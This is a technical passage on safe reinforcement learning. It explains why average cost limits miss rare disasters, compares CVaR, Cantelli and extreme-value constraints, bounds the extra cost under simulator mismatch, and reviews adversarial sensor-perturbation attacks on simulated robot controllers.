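The limit does guarantee something about single episodes. Let $G$ be the total cost of an episode. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

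$$\Pr(G\ge x)\le\frac{d}{x}$$

With $d=25$, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000, which is the rate policy B reaches. For $x=1$ the bound is 25, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. With a limit of 0.01, at most 1% of episodes could contain an unsafe step. A limit of zero requires practically every episode to cost nothing, because non-negative costs cannot otherwise average zero.

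The total also does not show how the unsafe steps are distributed within an episode. Twenty-five separate one-step slips give the same total as one excursion of 25 steps, although the robot may be able to recover from a slip but not from the excursion. Only state-wise safety, which requires the condition to hold at every step, rules out both.

### Starting states and prompts

The expected cost is also an average over the states in which episodes begin. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 0 in the 95% of obstacle layouts that are easy and 500 in the 5% that are hard. The average is again 25, but an episode that begins in a hard layout incurs 20 times the permitted cost.

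*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets a stricter target, requiring the probability of staying safe to reach a chosen level from every possible starting state. The method trains a backup policy purely to avoid unsafe states, and uses that policy's action whenever the main policy proposes one that is too risky. In small grid worlds and similar tasks, it reached the target in almost all cases. Safety varied more from task to task with methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

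For a language model, the starting state is the user's prompt. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative scores for harmless ones, then used a Lagrange multiplier to maximise helpfulness under a limit on average harmfulness. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object that very safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others. If nine answers score −2 and the tenth scores +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. Markov's inequality does not apply here because it requires non-negative costs. Peng and colleagues therefore apply the constraint to each prompt separately.

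### Discounting over time

Because late violations add so little to the discounted cost, a limit on it can reject the safer of two robots. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that is unsafe for its first 30 steps and safe from then on has a discounted cost of

$$\frac{1-0.99^{30}}{1-0.99}\approx 26$$

and exceeds a limit of 25. A robot that is safe for 500 steps and unsafe for the remaining 500 has a discounted cost of only about 0.65.

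A policy that is unsafe on a quarter of its steps, spread evenly, has a discounted cost of about 25 and a total cost of 250. The experiments in *SB-TRPO* use the discounted cost in training but report the total cost.

Goodall and Belardinelli also argue that discounted costs constrain long-run behaviour poorly. They instead train their backup policy with a rule that assigns the same cost to every episode that becomes unsafe, however late this happens.

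### Errors in measuring the average

Rare disasters are hard to detect in a sample. Many experiments use 20,000 steps of data per update, which is 20 full episodes. Policy B produces no disaster in about 60% of such batches. The learner then estimates its cost as 0, and CPO treats the full limit of 25 as slack it can use to gain reward. One disaster in the batch raises the estimate to 50, so no batch of this size can give the true value of 25.

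Testing the finished policy has the same problem. There is a 28% chance that 50 episodes of policy B will contain no disaster. To show with 95% confidence that disasters occur in fewer than one episode in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a disaster.

Critics reduce the noise but introduce their own errors. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, compared three ways of estimating advantages for a simulated point robot. Complete observed returns led to more violations than the usual mixture of returns and critic predictions, which they attribute to noise. One-step predictions gave the lowest score, which they attribute to bias in the critic.

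The ablations in *SB-TRPO* seem to contradict this, but the choice of estimator there mainly changed how cautious the method was at a given safety setting. Removing the critics raised the share of safe episodes from 51% to 68% for the point robot and from 40% to 66% for the car, but it also reduced reward steeply. With a slightly stricter safety setting, the version with critics reached about the same balance of safety and reward as the version without them.

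Measured costs can also differ between training and testing when the task is unchanged. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial problems such as running power generators and scheduling maintenance. In six of the eight environments in its main comparison, at least one algorithm's cost in evaluation differed from its cost at the end of training by both more than 100 and more than 30%. TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit of 25 in five of the eight environments, the most of any algorithm, and CPO met it in four. Most of these environments are deterministic, and a conventional optimisation solver can satisfy all their constraints, so the algorithms failed to find solutions that exist.

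### Safe episodes on Safety Gymnasium

*SB-TRPO* reports how often an episode has no violations, which average costs do not show. Its experiments cover seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest version of each navigation task, with 20 million training steps and five seeds. Every competing method had a cost limit of 0 instead of the usual 25. The table gives the share of episodes with zero cost, followed in brackets by the average reward over all episodes.

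| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car circle | 86% (8.7) | 99% (0.96) | 99% (7.5) |
| Point push | 59% (−0.47) | 77% (−1.6) | 79% (0.43) |
| Car push | 65% (−0.20) | 93% (−1.4) | 71% (0.53) |
| Point goal | 47% (2.8) | 86% (−1.5) | 68% (2.4) |
| Car goal | 45% (2.6) | 82% (−0.89) | 66% (2.1) |
| Hopper velocity | 58% (890) | 100% (880) | 100% (860) |
| Swimmer velocity | 57% (40) | 99% (−3.8) | 98% (49) |

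CPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, but its reward was negative on five of them. In the goal tasks, a negative total means the robot moved away from its goal. In recorded videos, the CPO car stays out of the area containing the hazards and the goal, and the CPO swimmer stays in place or moves backwards. On the car's goal task, C-TRPO had the highest share of safe episodes (89%) and the lowest reward (−2.1). On the hopper, however, CPO was safe in every episode and earned almost as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian.

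CPO's recovery step is one reason for its low rewards. Suppose the agent can earn reward only by entering a room where one action is dangerous and another is safe and rewarding. It can reduce its cost by choosing the safe action more often or by entering the room less often. The paper proves that, in an example of this kind with a cost limit of zero, CPO never raises the probability of entering above its initial value. If that value was 0.3, the agent can never earn more than 30% of the best safe reward. Measurements from the car's circle task fit this account, as CPO's steps were mostly at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it.

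With a cost limit of zero, the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian can only rise, so the result depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. On the hopper, the share of safe episodes had a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across runs, so hardly any individual run was close to the 58% in the table.

CPO's average cost was below 25 on all seven tasks, so it would have passed the usual test on every one. On the car's goal task, the average was 13, but 82% of episodes had zero cost. The other 18% must therefore have averaged about 72, a pattern that resembles policy B's.

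On the swimming task, a looser limit produces a policy closer to policy A. When the limit was raised from 0 to 15, the percentage of CPO's swimming episodes that were safe fell from 99% to 0.1%. A swimmer that moves at a steady speed can reach the limit by going slightly too fast in every episode. On the point robot's goal task, the same change lowered the percentage of safe episodes under CPO from 86% to 69%. The average reward, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, rose from −1.3 to 0.29.

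The paper concludes that a positive limit works in practice as a setting to tune. It estimates that an agent needs anywhere from about 17 violations to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks. But the results weaken the case for SB-TRPO, because some competitors improve greatly when the limit suits the task. At a limit of 15 on the point robot's goal task, C-TRPO was safe in 66% of episodes and scored 1.2 on that adjusted reward, close to SB-TRPO's 68% and 1.6. No method came near perfect safety on the goal and pushing tasks. The paper attributes this partly to noisy gradients and to costs that arise only on contact with a hazard, so the agent learns nothing from near misses.

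### Conditional value at risk

Several methods limit the cost of the worst episodes instead of the expected cost. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. At $\alpha=0.125$, the level Kim and Oh use, policy A has a CVaR of 25. Policy B has a CVaR of 200, because its disasters all fall within the worst eighth of episodes. Policy A therefore satisfies a CVaR limit of 25, while policy B exceeds it.

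Estimating CVaR directly from a few bad episodes is noisy. Kim and Oh instead assume that the discounted cost of an episode follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At $\alpha=0.125$ this is $\mu+1.65\sigma$.

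To obtain $\sigma$, the method trains an additional critic to predict the square of the future cost. If $G'$ is the discounted cost from the next step onwards, then

$$(C+\gamma G')^2=C^2+2\gamma\,C\,G'+\gamma^2G'^2$$

so the critic can learn from one step at a time, as an ordinary cost critic does. The policy update then follows CPO, with an estimate of the new policy's CVaR in place of the surrogate cost.

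On Safety Gym navigation tasks, CPO with the point robot entered hazards on 2.0% of steps on average, within Kim and Oh's 2.5% limit, but its CVaR was 5.8%. TRC had an average of 0.3% and a CVaR of 1.7%. It is hard to tell from these experiments how much reward is lost by reducing violations, because the main score divides reward by one plus the number of violations. Kim and Oh observe that reward tends to fall as violations fall, although TRC has few violations and high reward in their plot for the point robot.

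The Gaussian assumption can badly underestimate the cost of rare disasters. Policy B's episode cost has a standard deviation of about 156, so the formula gives a CVaR of 441 at $\alpha=0.01$, but the worst 1% of its episodes all have a cost of 1,000.

### Cantelli's bound

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds $d$, and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For any distribution with a finite mean and variance, and any $x>0$, Cantelli's inequality states that

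$$\Pr(G-\mu\ge x)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+x^2}$$

Setting $x=d-\mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the constraint

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\le d$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$ the square root is exactly 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter, but this one still rejects many acceptable policies. Policy B's cost exceeds 100 in 2.5% of episodes, so it would meet a requirement that this happen in at most 5%. The Cantelli constraint would reject policy B, because the constraint's left-hand side is about 705.

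The method, Canary, extends CPO and adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. Without discounting, an unsafe step of cost 1 adds $1+2y$ to the squared total when the accumulated cost is $y$. The first unsafe step adds 1 and the eleventh adds 21, so an unsafe step counts more towards the constraint in episodes that have already accumulated more cost.

The table shows the percentage of episodes above the limit, with the reward in brackets. The allowed percentage was 2%. Each figure is an average of 30 runs over the second half of training. CPO here directly limits the probability of exceeding $d$, and CVaR-CPO limits CVaR.

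| Task | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| Point goal | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| Icy lake | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task and the lowest reward of these three methods. Its reward was about a third of CPO's on the goal task and two fifths on the ant. Unconstrained PPO's reward was 1,321 on the ant and 69 on the goal task, roughly 16 times Canary's. On the goal task, Canary and CVaR-CPO each kept their violation rate within 2% in 87% of runs, so Canary's lower reward there came with a larger margin but no more successful runs.

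Canary's main advantage is statistical. With $N$ episodes in a batch, an estimate of CVaR at level $\varepsilon$ uses only about $\varepsilon N$ of them, or two out of 100 at $\varepsilon=0.02$. The mean and variance use every episode that has any cost. The advantage is much larger when most episodes have some cost, as with battery use, than when only a few do.

The same experiments provide evidence against Gaussian tails. On the ant and the goal task, the limit ended up 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the average cost. Under a Gaussian distribution, the chance of exceeding it would be around one in a billion and one in ten million, respectively. The actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher. These margins also fall short of the seven standard deviations that the Cantelli constraint requires, so the policies did not satisfy it. They still kept the rate of exceeding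 the limit within 2% because the inequality is conservative.

### Extreme-value modelling

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a curve to the tail. Extreme-value theory shows that, above a high enough threshold, the excesses of many random quantities approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale $\nu$ and a shape $\xi$, and larger values of $\xi$ mean heavier tails. The size that a fraction $q$ of the excesses stay below is

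$$z_q=\frac{\nu}{\xi}\left((1-q)^{-\xi}-1\right)$$

EVO uses the average cost as the threshold and requires $J_C(\pi)+z_q\le d$, so the safety margin $z_q$ grows as the tail gets heavier. With $\nu=5$, $q=0.9$ and a limit of 25, the average cost can be at most 10.4 if $\xi=0.2$, but only 3.4 if $\xi=0.5$. EVO also reuses data from earlier policies to get enough extreme episodes for the fit.

EVO kept its average cost below 25 on Safety Gymnasium tasks after an initial learning phase, and earned about as much reward as CPO. On one goal task CPO earned more but exceeded the limit. When Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted margin with a constant one, the agent still met the limit but earned less. Of the methods that account for more than the mean cost, EVO thus appears to give up the least reward, although its tests used a looser requirement than Canary's.

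Gao and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violation, but they guarantee only that the expected cost stays within the limit after each update, and their curves show average costs. Individual episodes may still exceed 25. The theory also requires a high threshold, and the average is not a high one. They acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ little from ordinary ones.

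### The tail of the training environment

CVaR, Cantelli's bound and the Pareto fit all describe how costs vary under the transition kernel that produced the training data. They protect against chance variation in the nominal environment, but a different kernel can shift the whole cost distribution. Policy A has a cost of exactly 25 in every training episode, so its variance is zero and it satisfies both a CVaR limit and a Cantelli constraint of 25. If a slippery floor doubles the length of each excursion, the policy's cost rises to 50 in every episode.

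## Why a limit met in training can fail in a disturbed environment

Lagrangian methods, CPO and projection methods all check the cost limit with data from the nominal environment. With the transition kernel $P$ written out, the expected cost is

$$J_C^P(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_P^\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,C(s,a)$$

where $d_P^\pi$ is the discounted state distribution when $\pi$ runs under $P$. At best, training establishes that $J_C^P(\pi)\le d$ for the nominal kernel. Under another kernel $P'$ the same policy visits different states, and without further assumptions about $P'$ its cost could be anything from zero to the maximum. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, name three reasons why the kernels may differ: the environment changes over time, the simulator is inaccurate, or someone attacks the system.

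### Where disturbances enter

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disturbances by whether they affect the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. The environment group includes both forces on the state and changed physical parameters, which are worth separating.

| Entry point | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A faulty sensor reports the wrong position | The policy chooses an action for a state the robot is not in |
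| Actions | A worn motor delivers less torque than commanded | The robot carries out a different action |
| Forces on the state | A gust of wind pushes the robot | The robot ends up in a different next state |
| Parameters | The load is heavier or the floor more slippery | The robot responds differently to its actions, often for a whole episode |

A corrupted observation changes how the agent acts but leaves the kernel unchanged. If the agent observes $\nu(s)$ when the true state is $s$, it acts according to $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, which is in effect a different policy from the one that met the limit. The other three kinds of disturbance change the kernel. Gu and colleagues also include errors in the observed reward, but these matter only during learning, because a finished policy doesn't use the reward.

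The categories overlap in practice. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) suggests modelling higher friction as extra forces at the contact points. Researchers also sometimes disturb actions to approximate changed dynamics, as *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) notes. This approximation has limits, since no disturbance of a car's engine torque can reproduce a sideways gust.

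### Random, systematic and adversarial disturbances

Disturbances of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose wind moves a robot 1 cm to the left or right at every step, and the policy does not correct for it. After 100 steps, the robot is typically about 10 cm off course if the direction is random each time, but 1 metre off course if the wind always blows to the left. An adversary with the same strength can choose the direction at each step, and so push the robot towards whichever hazard is nearest.

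Random disturbances can break a limit because the costs they add do not cancel out. A robot that always runs just below its speed threshold incurs no cost. Random variation in its speed, equally likely to be up or down, could put it over the threshold on about half its steps. If each of those steps costs 1, a 1,000-step episode would cost about 500, against the usual limit of 25, and the slower steps would not reduce that total.

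### The two-action problem with more accidents

In the problem with the actions "fast" and "slow", the best policy in training goes fast half the time and causes 0.05 accidents per episode, exactly the limit. Suppose a wet road raises the accident probability of going fast from 0.1 to 0.3. The trained policy still goes fast half the time, so its expected cost becomes $0.5\times0.3=0.15$, three times the limit. Its average reward stays at 0.7, so an operator who monitors only the reward will not notice the increase in accidents.

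A learner still in training would adapt to the disturbance. At the old multiplier of 6, the penalised reward for going fast falls to $1-6\times0.3=-0.8$, below the 0.4 for going slow. The multiplier would eventually settle around 2, and the best policy would go fast in one episode out of six, for an average reward of 0.5. But the multiplier, like CPO's recovery step and PCPO's projection, acts only during training, so the finished policy does not change. Even a multiplier that kept updating after deployment would respond only after the agent had incurred some of the extra cost.

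### Why the best policy has no safety margin

A trained policy might stay within the limit under small disturbances if its cost in training were well below that limit. Constrained optimisation tends to remove this margin, because an agent can usually gain more reward by letting its cost rise towards the limit.

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the limit, and a problem tempting if it has at least one such policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, since no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one. The two-action problem is tempting because always going fast earns 1, compared with 0.7 for the even split.

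Their lemma states that the best policy in a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly $d$. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that the best policy $\pi^*$ costs less than $d$, and let $\pi'$ be a tempting policy, which must cost more than $d$.
2. At the start of each episode, toss a biased coin. With probability $w$ follow $\pi'$ for the whole episode, and otherwise follow $\pi^*$, where

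$$w=\frac{d-J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi^*)}$$

3. The expected cost of this mixture is $wJ_C(\pi')+(1-w)J_C(\pi^*)=d$, so it meets the limit.
4. Its expected reward is $wJ(\pi')+(1-w)J(\pi^*)$, which is higher than $J(\pi^*)$ because $\pi'$ earns more. So $\pi^*$ was not the best policy after all.

For example, a cautious policy that goes fast 20% of the time earns 0.52 at a cost of 0.02, while "always fast" earns 1 at a cost of 0.1. A mixture with weight $w=0.03/0.08=0.375$ on "always fast" earns 0.7 at a cost of 0.05, the same as the even split.

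The mixture needs the result of the coin toss to be stored throughout the episode, which an ordinary policy $\pi(a|s)$ cannot do. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the policy class to the form $\pi(a|s,o)$, where $o$ is a stored 0 or 1. Without an extension like this, the lemma can fail. If the only available policies are "always fast" and "always slow", the best one within the limit is "always slow", which leaves the whole limit unused.

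Liu and colleagues remark that the enlargement is usually unnecessary, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set in most environments. Connectedness guarantees that some policy has a cost of exactly $d$, but not that this policy is the best one. The convexity behind the zero duality gap is a stronger reason, because a memoryless policy can match the mixture's expected reward and cost if every stochastic policy is available.

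The lemma describes the optimum, which the algorithms are designed to approach, though real training may stop short of it or overshoot. In Lagrangian methods, for example, the multiplier falls while expected cost is below the limit, which reduces the penalty on cost until expected cost rises to the limit. At the optimum, any disturbance that raises the policy's expected cost breaks the limit.

A looser limit can make a problem non-tempting, but this does not guarantee safety either. With a limit of 0.2 in the two-action problem, the best policy always goes fast and has a cost of 0.1, half the limit. The wet road raises its cost to 0.3, which exceeds the limit.

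### Exploiting errors in the simulator

Optimisation can also make a policy less safe by leading it to situations where the simulator is wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a model with 99% average accuracy may still fail on one crucial transition, which an agent can learn to visit repeatedly.

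Suppose two fast routes each have a true accident probability of 0.1, but the simulator's estimates are 0.05 and 0.15. These errors average to zero, but the best policy in the simulator always takes the first route, which appears to meet the limit of 0.05 and earns the full reward of 1. The policy's true accident rate is twice the limit. Because training favours policies that appear to combine high reward with a low accident rate, it tends to select those whose accident rate the simulator underestimates.

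### How much a changed kernel can add to the cost

CPO's error bound applies when the policy changes and the transition kernel stays fixed. A similar argument bounds the effect of changing the kernel from $P$ to $P'$ under a fixed policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between $P(\cdot|s,a)$ and $P'(\cdot|s,a)$ over all states and actions, and let the cost at each step lie between 0 and $C_{\max}$.

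1. Start the policy from the same distribution of states under both kernels. Each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the distance between the two state distributions, so after $t$ steps it is at most $t\varepsilon$.
2. The policy is the same in both cases, so the expected costs at step $t$ differ by at most $t\varepsilon C_{\max}$.
3. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

$$\left|J_C^{P'}(\pi)-J_C^P(\pi)\right|\le\varepsilon C_{\max}\left(\gamma+2\gamma^2+3\gamma^3+\cdots\right)=\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

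This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C_{\max}=1$, the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing because the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway.

Part of the problem is that the bound is loose. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, but $t\varepsilon$ passes 1 after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two state distributions still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap survives each step, so the distance after $t$ steps is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. For a disturbance that changes only the kernel, their bound becomes

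$$\left|J_C^{P'}(\pi)-J_C^P(\pi)\right|\le C_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

which is about 50 for the same numbers.

Suppose a robot in the nominal environment stays in a safe state forever, at no cost. In the disturbed environment, each step carries a 0.01 chance of entering an unsafe state that it can never leave and where every step costs 1. The probability that the robot has entered the unsafe state by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted cost rises from 0 to 49.75. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, the expected cost is about 900. Lobel and Parr use the mirror image of this example, with reward in place of cost, to prove that no smaller bound is possible.

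The same $\varepsilon$ can also have little effect. If the robot always climbed out after one step, the discounted cost would be only about 1. Although $\varepsilon$ measures how often transitions change, the discounted cost also depends on whether the robot can recover.

Total variation distance is also a poor measure of small physical changes. Suppose that a deterministic simulator puts a robot at an exact position, and a heavier load makes it stop 1 mm short. The two predictions share no outcome, so $\varepsilon=1$ and the bound is useless, although the cost may hardly change. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, measure how far the next state moves instead. If a disturbance displaces the next state by an average distance $D$, and the expected future cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the expected cost rises by at most

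$$\frac{\gamma L D}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=0.5$ per centimetre and $D=0.1$ cm, the increase is at most about 5. This bound is useful where future cost varies smoothly with the state, but near the edge of a staircase $L$ is very large because a shift of one centimetre can make the robot fall.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a related bound for a policy that receives an estimate of the real environment's characteristics. The policy's cost in deployment exceeds the limit $d$ by at most a constant times the average error in that estimate.

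### Training with a stricter limit

One remedy is to train with a limit $d'$ below the true limit $d$. In the two-action problem, this works well if the designer knows how high the accident probability can get. To stay within 0.05 accidents when that probability is 0.3, the policy can go fast in at most one episode in six, so the training limit should be $0.1/6\approx0.017$. The average reward then falls from 0.7 to 0.5, even when the road is dry. A training limit of 0.005 would be enough even if going fast always caused an accident, and the average reward would still be 0.43.

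Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, show more generally that the margin $d-d'$ is sufficient if it is at least

$$\frac{C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the total variation distance between the starting distributions, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the average distance between the kernels over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. If the starting distributions agree, the second term is the bound derived above, with an average in place of the maximum.

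This condition is hard to meet in long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C_{\max}=1$ and a discounted limit of 25, the margin cannot exceed 25, so the guarantee requires $\varepsilon_T$ to be at most about 0.0025. An $\varepsilon_T$ of 0.01 would require a margin of 99. A smaller margin may still be enough in practice, since the condition is based on the worst case, but the designer would have to guess its size.

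For some disturbances, no margin is large enough. In the example with the inescapable state, the robot has zero cost in the simulator, so it meets even a training limit of zero, but its real cost is still about 50. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes a similar failure with two actions, one of them unsafe, and a learned model that predicts zero cost for both. Feedback from the real environment reveals the violations and raises the multiplier, but the penalty is the multiplier times the predicted cost, so it remains zero for both actions and cannot steer the policy towards the safe one.

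A stricter limit can increase the real cost. Suppose the disturbance is fast traffic, which raises the accident probability of "slow" to 0.2 and leaves "fast" at 0.1. The even split has an expected cost of 0.15. The policy trained with the stricter limit of 0.017 goes slow more often, so its expected cost is 0.18. Lowering the limit moves the policy towards behaviour that was safe in the simulator, which helps only if that behaviour is also safer under the disturbance.

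As and colleagues replace the single margin with one that varies by state and action. They train across many versions of the simulator and add to the cost wherever these versions predict different next states. The policy can then use most of the limit where the simulator is reliable and avoid places where it is not. This may keep the agent out of safe regions, and it depends on the versions differing in the right places. If none of them contains the inescapable state, their predictions will not differ there. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) also penalises uncertainty in the model, but adjusts the size of the penalty using costs observed in the real environment.

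Tangri and Calliess test a new policy before deploying it, rather than relying on a margin for safety. They estimate its cost using real episodes from an older, safe policy, giving more weight to action sequences that the new policy is more likely to choose. They deploy the new policy only if a statistical upper bound on its cost is within the limit. An inaccurate simulator can increase the amount of data the test needs, but it does not weaken the guarantee. However, the guarantee assumes that the real environment's dynamics stay fixed, so it does not cover a disturbance that begins after the test.

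## Corrupted observations

Slightly wrong sensor readings can make a policy break its cost limit, even though the transition kernel stays the same. Liu and colleagues ran the first experiments on this problem in the paper where they also proved that the best policy in a tempting problem exactly reaches the cost limit.

In their model, an adversary chooses the false observation $\nu(s)$, and the resulting policy is $\pi\circ\nu$. The adversary may change each number in the observation by at most $\epsilon$, which was 0.05 for a simulated car and 0.025 for a drone and an ant. Faulty sensors and mistakes in perception software can also cause errors of this size, though those errors are not deliberately chosen.

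### Attacks that maximise cost or reward

Let $B(s)$ be the set of observations within the bound. The maximum-cost attack picks the one that leads to the most expected future cost, and the maximum-reward attack picks the one that leads to the most expected future reward:

$$\nu_C(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\left[Q_C^\pi(s,a)\right],\qquad \nu_R(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

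The policy selects its action from the false observation $\tilde s$, but the critic evaluates that action in the true state. To find $\tilde s$, the adversary starts from the true observation and takes up to 200 gradient steps through the critic and policy networks, projecting $\tilde s$ back within the bound whenever a step exceeds it. The adversary therefore needs access to both networks. This method only approximates the worst attack, because $Q^\pi$ and $Q_C^\pi$ are defined for a policy that receives correct observations from the next step on.

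An attack can cause harm by raising the reward. If it increases the reward of the best policy within the limit at all, then $\pi\circ\nu$ is a tempting policy and breaks the limit, as all tempting policies do.

Suppose the road in the two-action problem is wet half the time, and the agent can see whether it is. Going fast now causes an accident with probability 0.2 on a wet road and never on a dry one. The best policy goes fast on every dry road and on half the wet ones, for an average reward of 0.85 and an accident rate of 0.05, exactly the limit. If an adversary makes every wet road look dry, the policy always goes fast, so its reward rises to 1 and its accident rate doubles to 0.1. An adversary that wanted to lower the reward would make every dry road look wet. The reward would then fall to 0.7, and the accident rate would stay at 0.05.

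An operator who watches only the reward would not notice the first of these attacks. Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it does not lower the reward. They argue that speed and progress towards a goal are easy to monitor, whereas a safety signal may register nothing until a collision. Their definition ignores increases in reward because, they say, operators usually set only a minimum for performance. An operator who also investigated unusually high rewards might notice some of these attacks.

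### What the attacks did to trained policies

Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian policies with a PID multiplier and a cost limit of 5, then attacked them. The car, the drone and the ant each learned a circle task and a running task. In the running task, the robot incurs a cost for crossing either of two side boundaries and for exceeding a speed limit. The table gives average rewards, with costs in brackets, over five training seeds and 50 episodes per policy. The "action-difference" attack changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible.

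| Task | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 (0.16) | 553 (17) | 501 (0.04) | 625 (184) | 625 (184) |
| Drone-Run | 346 (0.0) | 347 (21) | 351 (48) | 340 (79) | 359 (79) |
| Ant-Run | 703 (1.3) | 700 (2.2) | 692 (7.1) | 693 (66) | 714 (121) |
| Car-Circle | 447 (1.3) | 404 (30) | 181 (4.9) | 248 (39) | 296 (89) |
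| Drone-Circle | 707 (4.6) | 659 (14) | 265 (42) | 153 (24) | 122 (20) |
| Ant-Circle | 187 (4.5) | 184 (4.9) | 178 (4.9) | 186 (67) | 232 (81) |

A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means nearly one violation per step. The reward also rose by 11%. On Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, the maximum-reward attack also produced a higher cost than the maximum-cost attack, which could not happen if the maximum-cost attack found the highest possible cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the strength of each attack in practice depends heavily on how well its critic has learned.

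The maximum-reward attack was not always stealthy. It lowered the reward by a third on Car-Circle and by more than four fifths on Drone-Circle, where anyone watching the reward would have noticed. Total cost can also mislead on Drone-Circle, because episodes can end early. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a drone in this task with increasingly large perturbations. As the perturbations grew, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Cost per step nearly tripled, but the shorter episodes held down the total. Early endings may also explain the modest costs in the table.

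Random noise alone pushed the cost above 5 on four of the six tasks. A faulty sensor could therefore push the cost over the limit, though it would usually do much less damage than an adversary.

### Why disrupting the policy is not enough

Researchers designed the action-difference attack for ordinary reinforcement learning, where attackers aim to lower the reward. A large change in action need not be dangerous. A car that brakes or steers erratically may earn less reward and stay further below its speed limit, as apparently happened on Car-Run. The drones were an exception, with costs of 48 and 42.

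Liu and colleagues tried to improve the attack by using it only in the 10% of states with the highest predicted future cost. This raised the cost on Car-Circle from 4.9 to 22, but lowered it on Drone-Run from 48 to 1.8. They also tested an attack that minimises reward, which reduced the reward on Car-Run to 497 and the cost to zero. The cost was at most 1.2 on the three other tasks they tried.

A defence built to preserve reward may therefore prepare an agent for attacks that hardly threaten its cost limit. Work on corrupted observations often still aims to preserve reward. For example, the 2025 paper *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* seeks the policy with the highest reward under perturbed observations, with no cost constraint in its objective.

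### Other training algorithms

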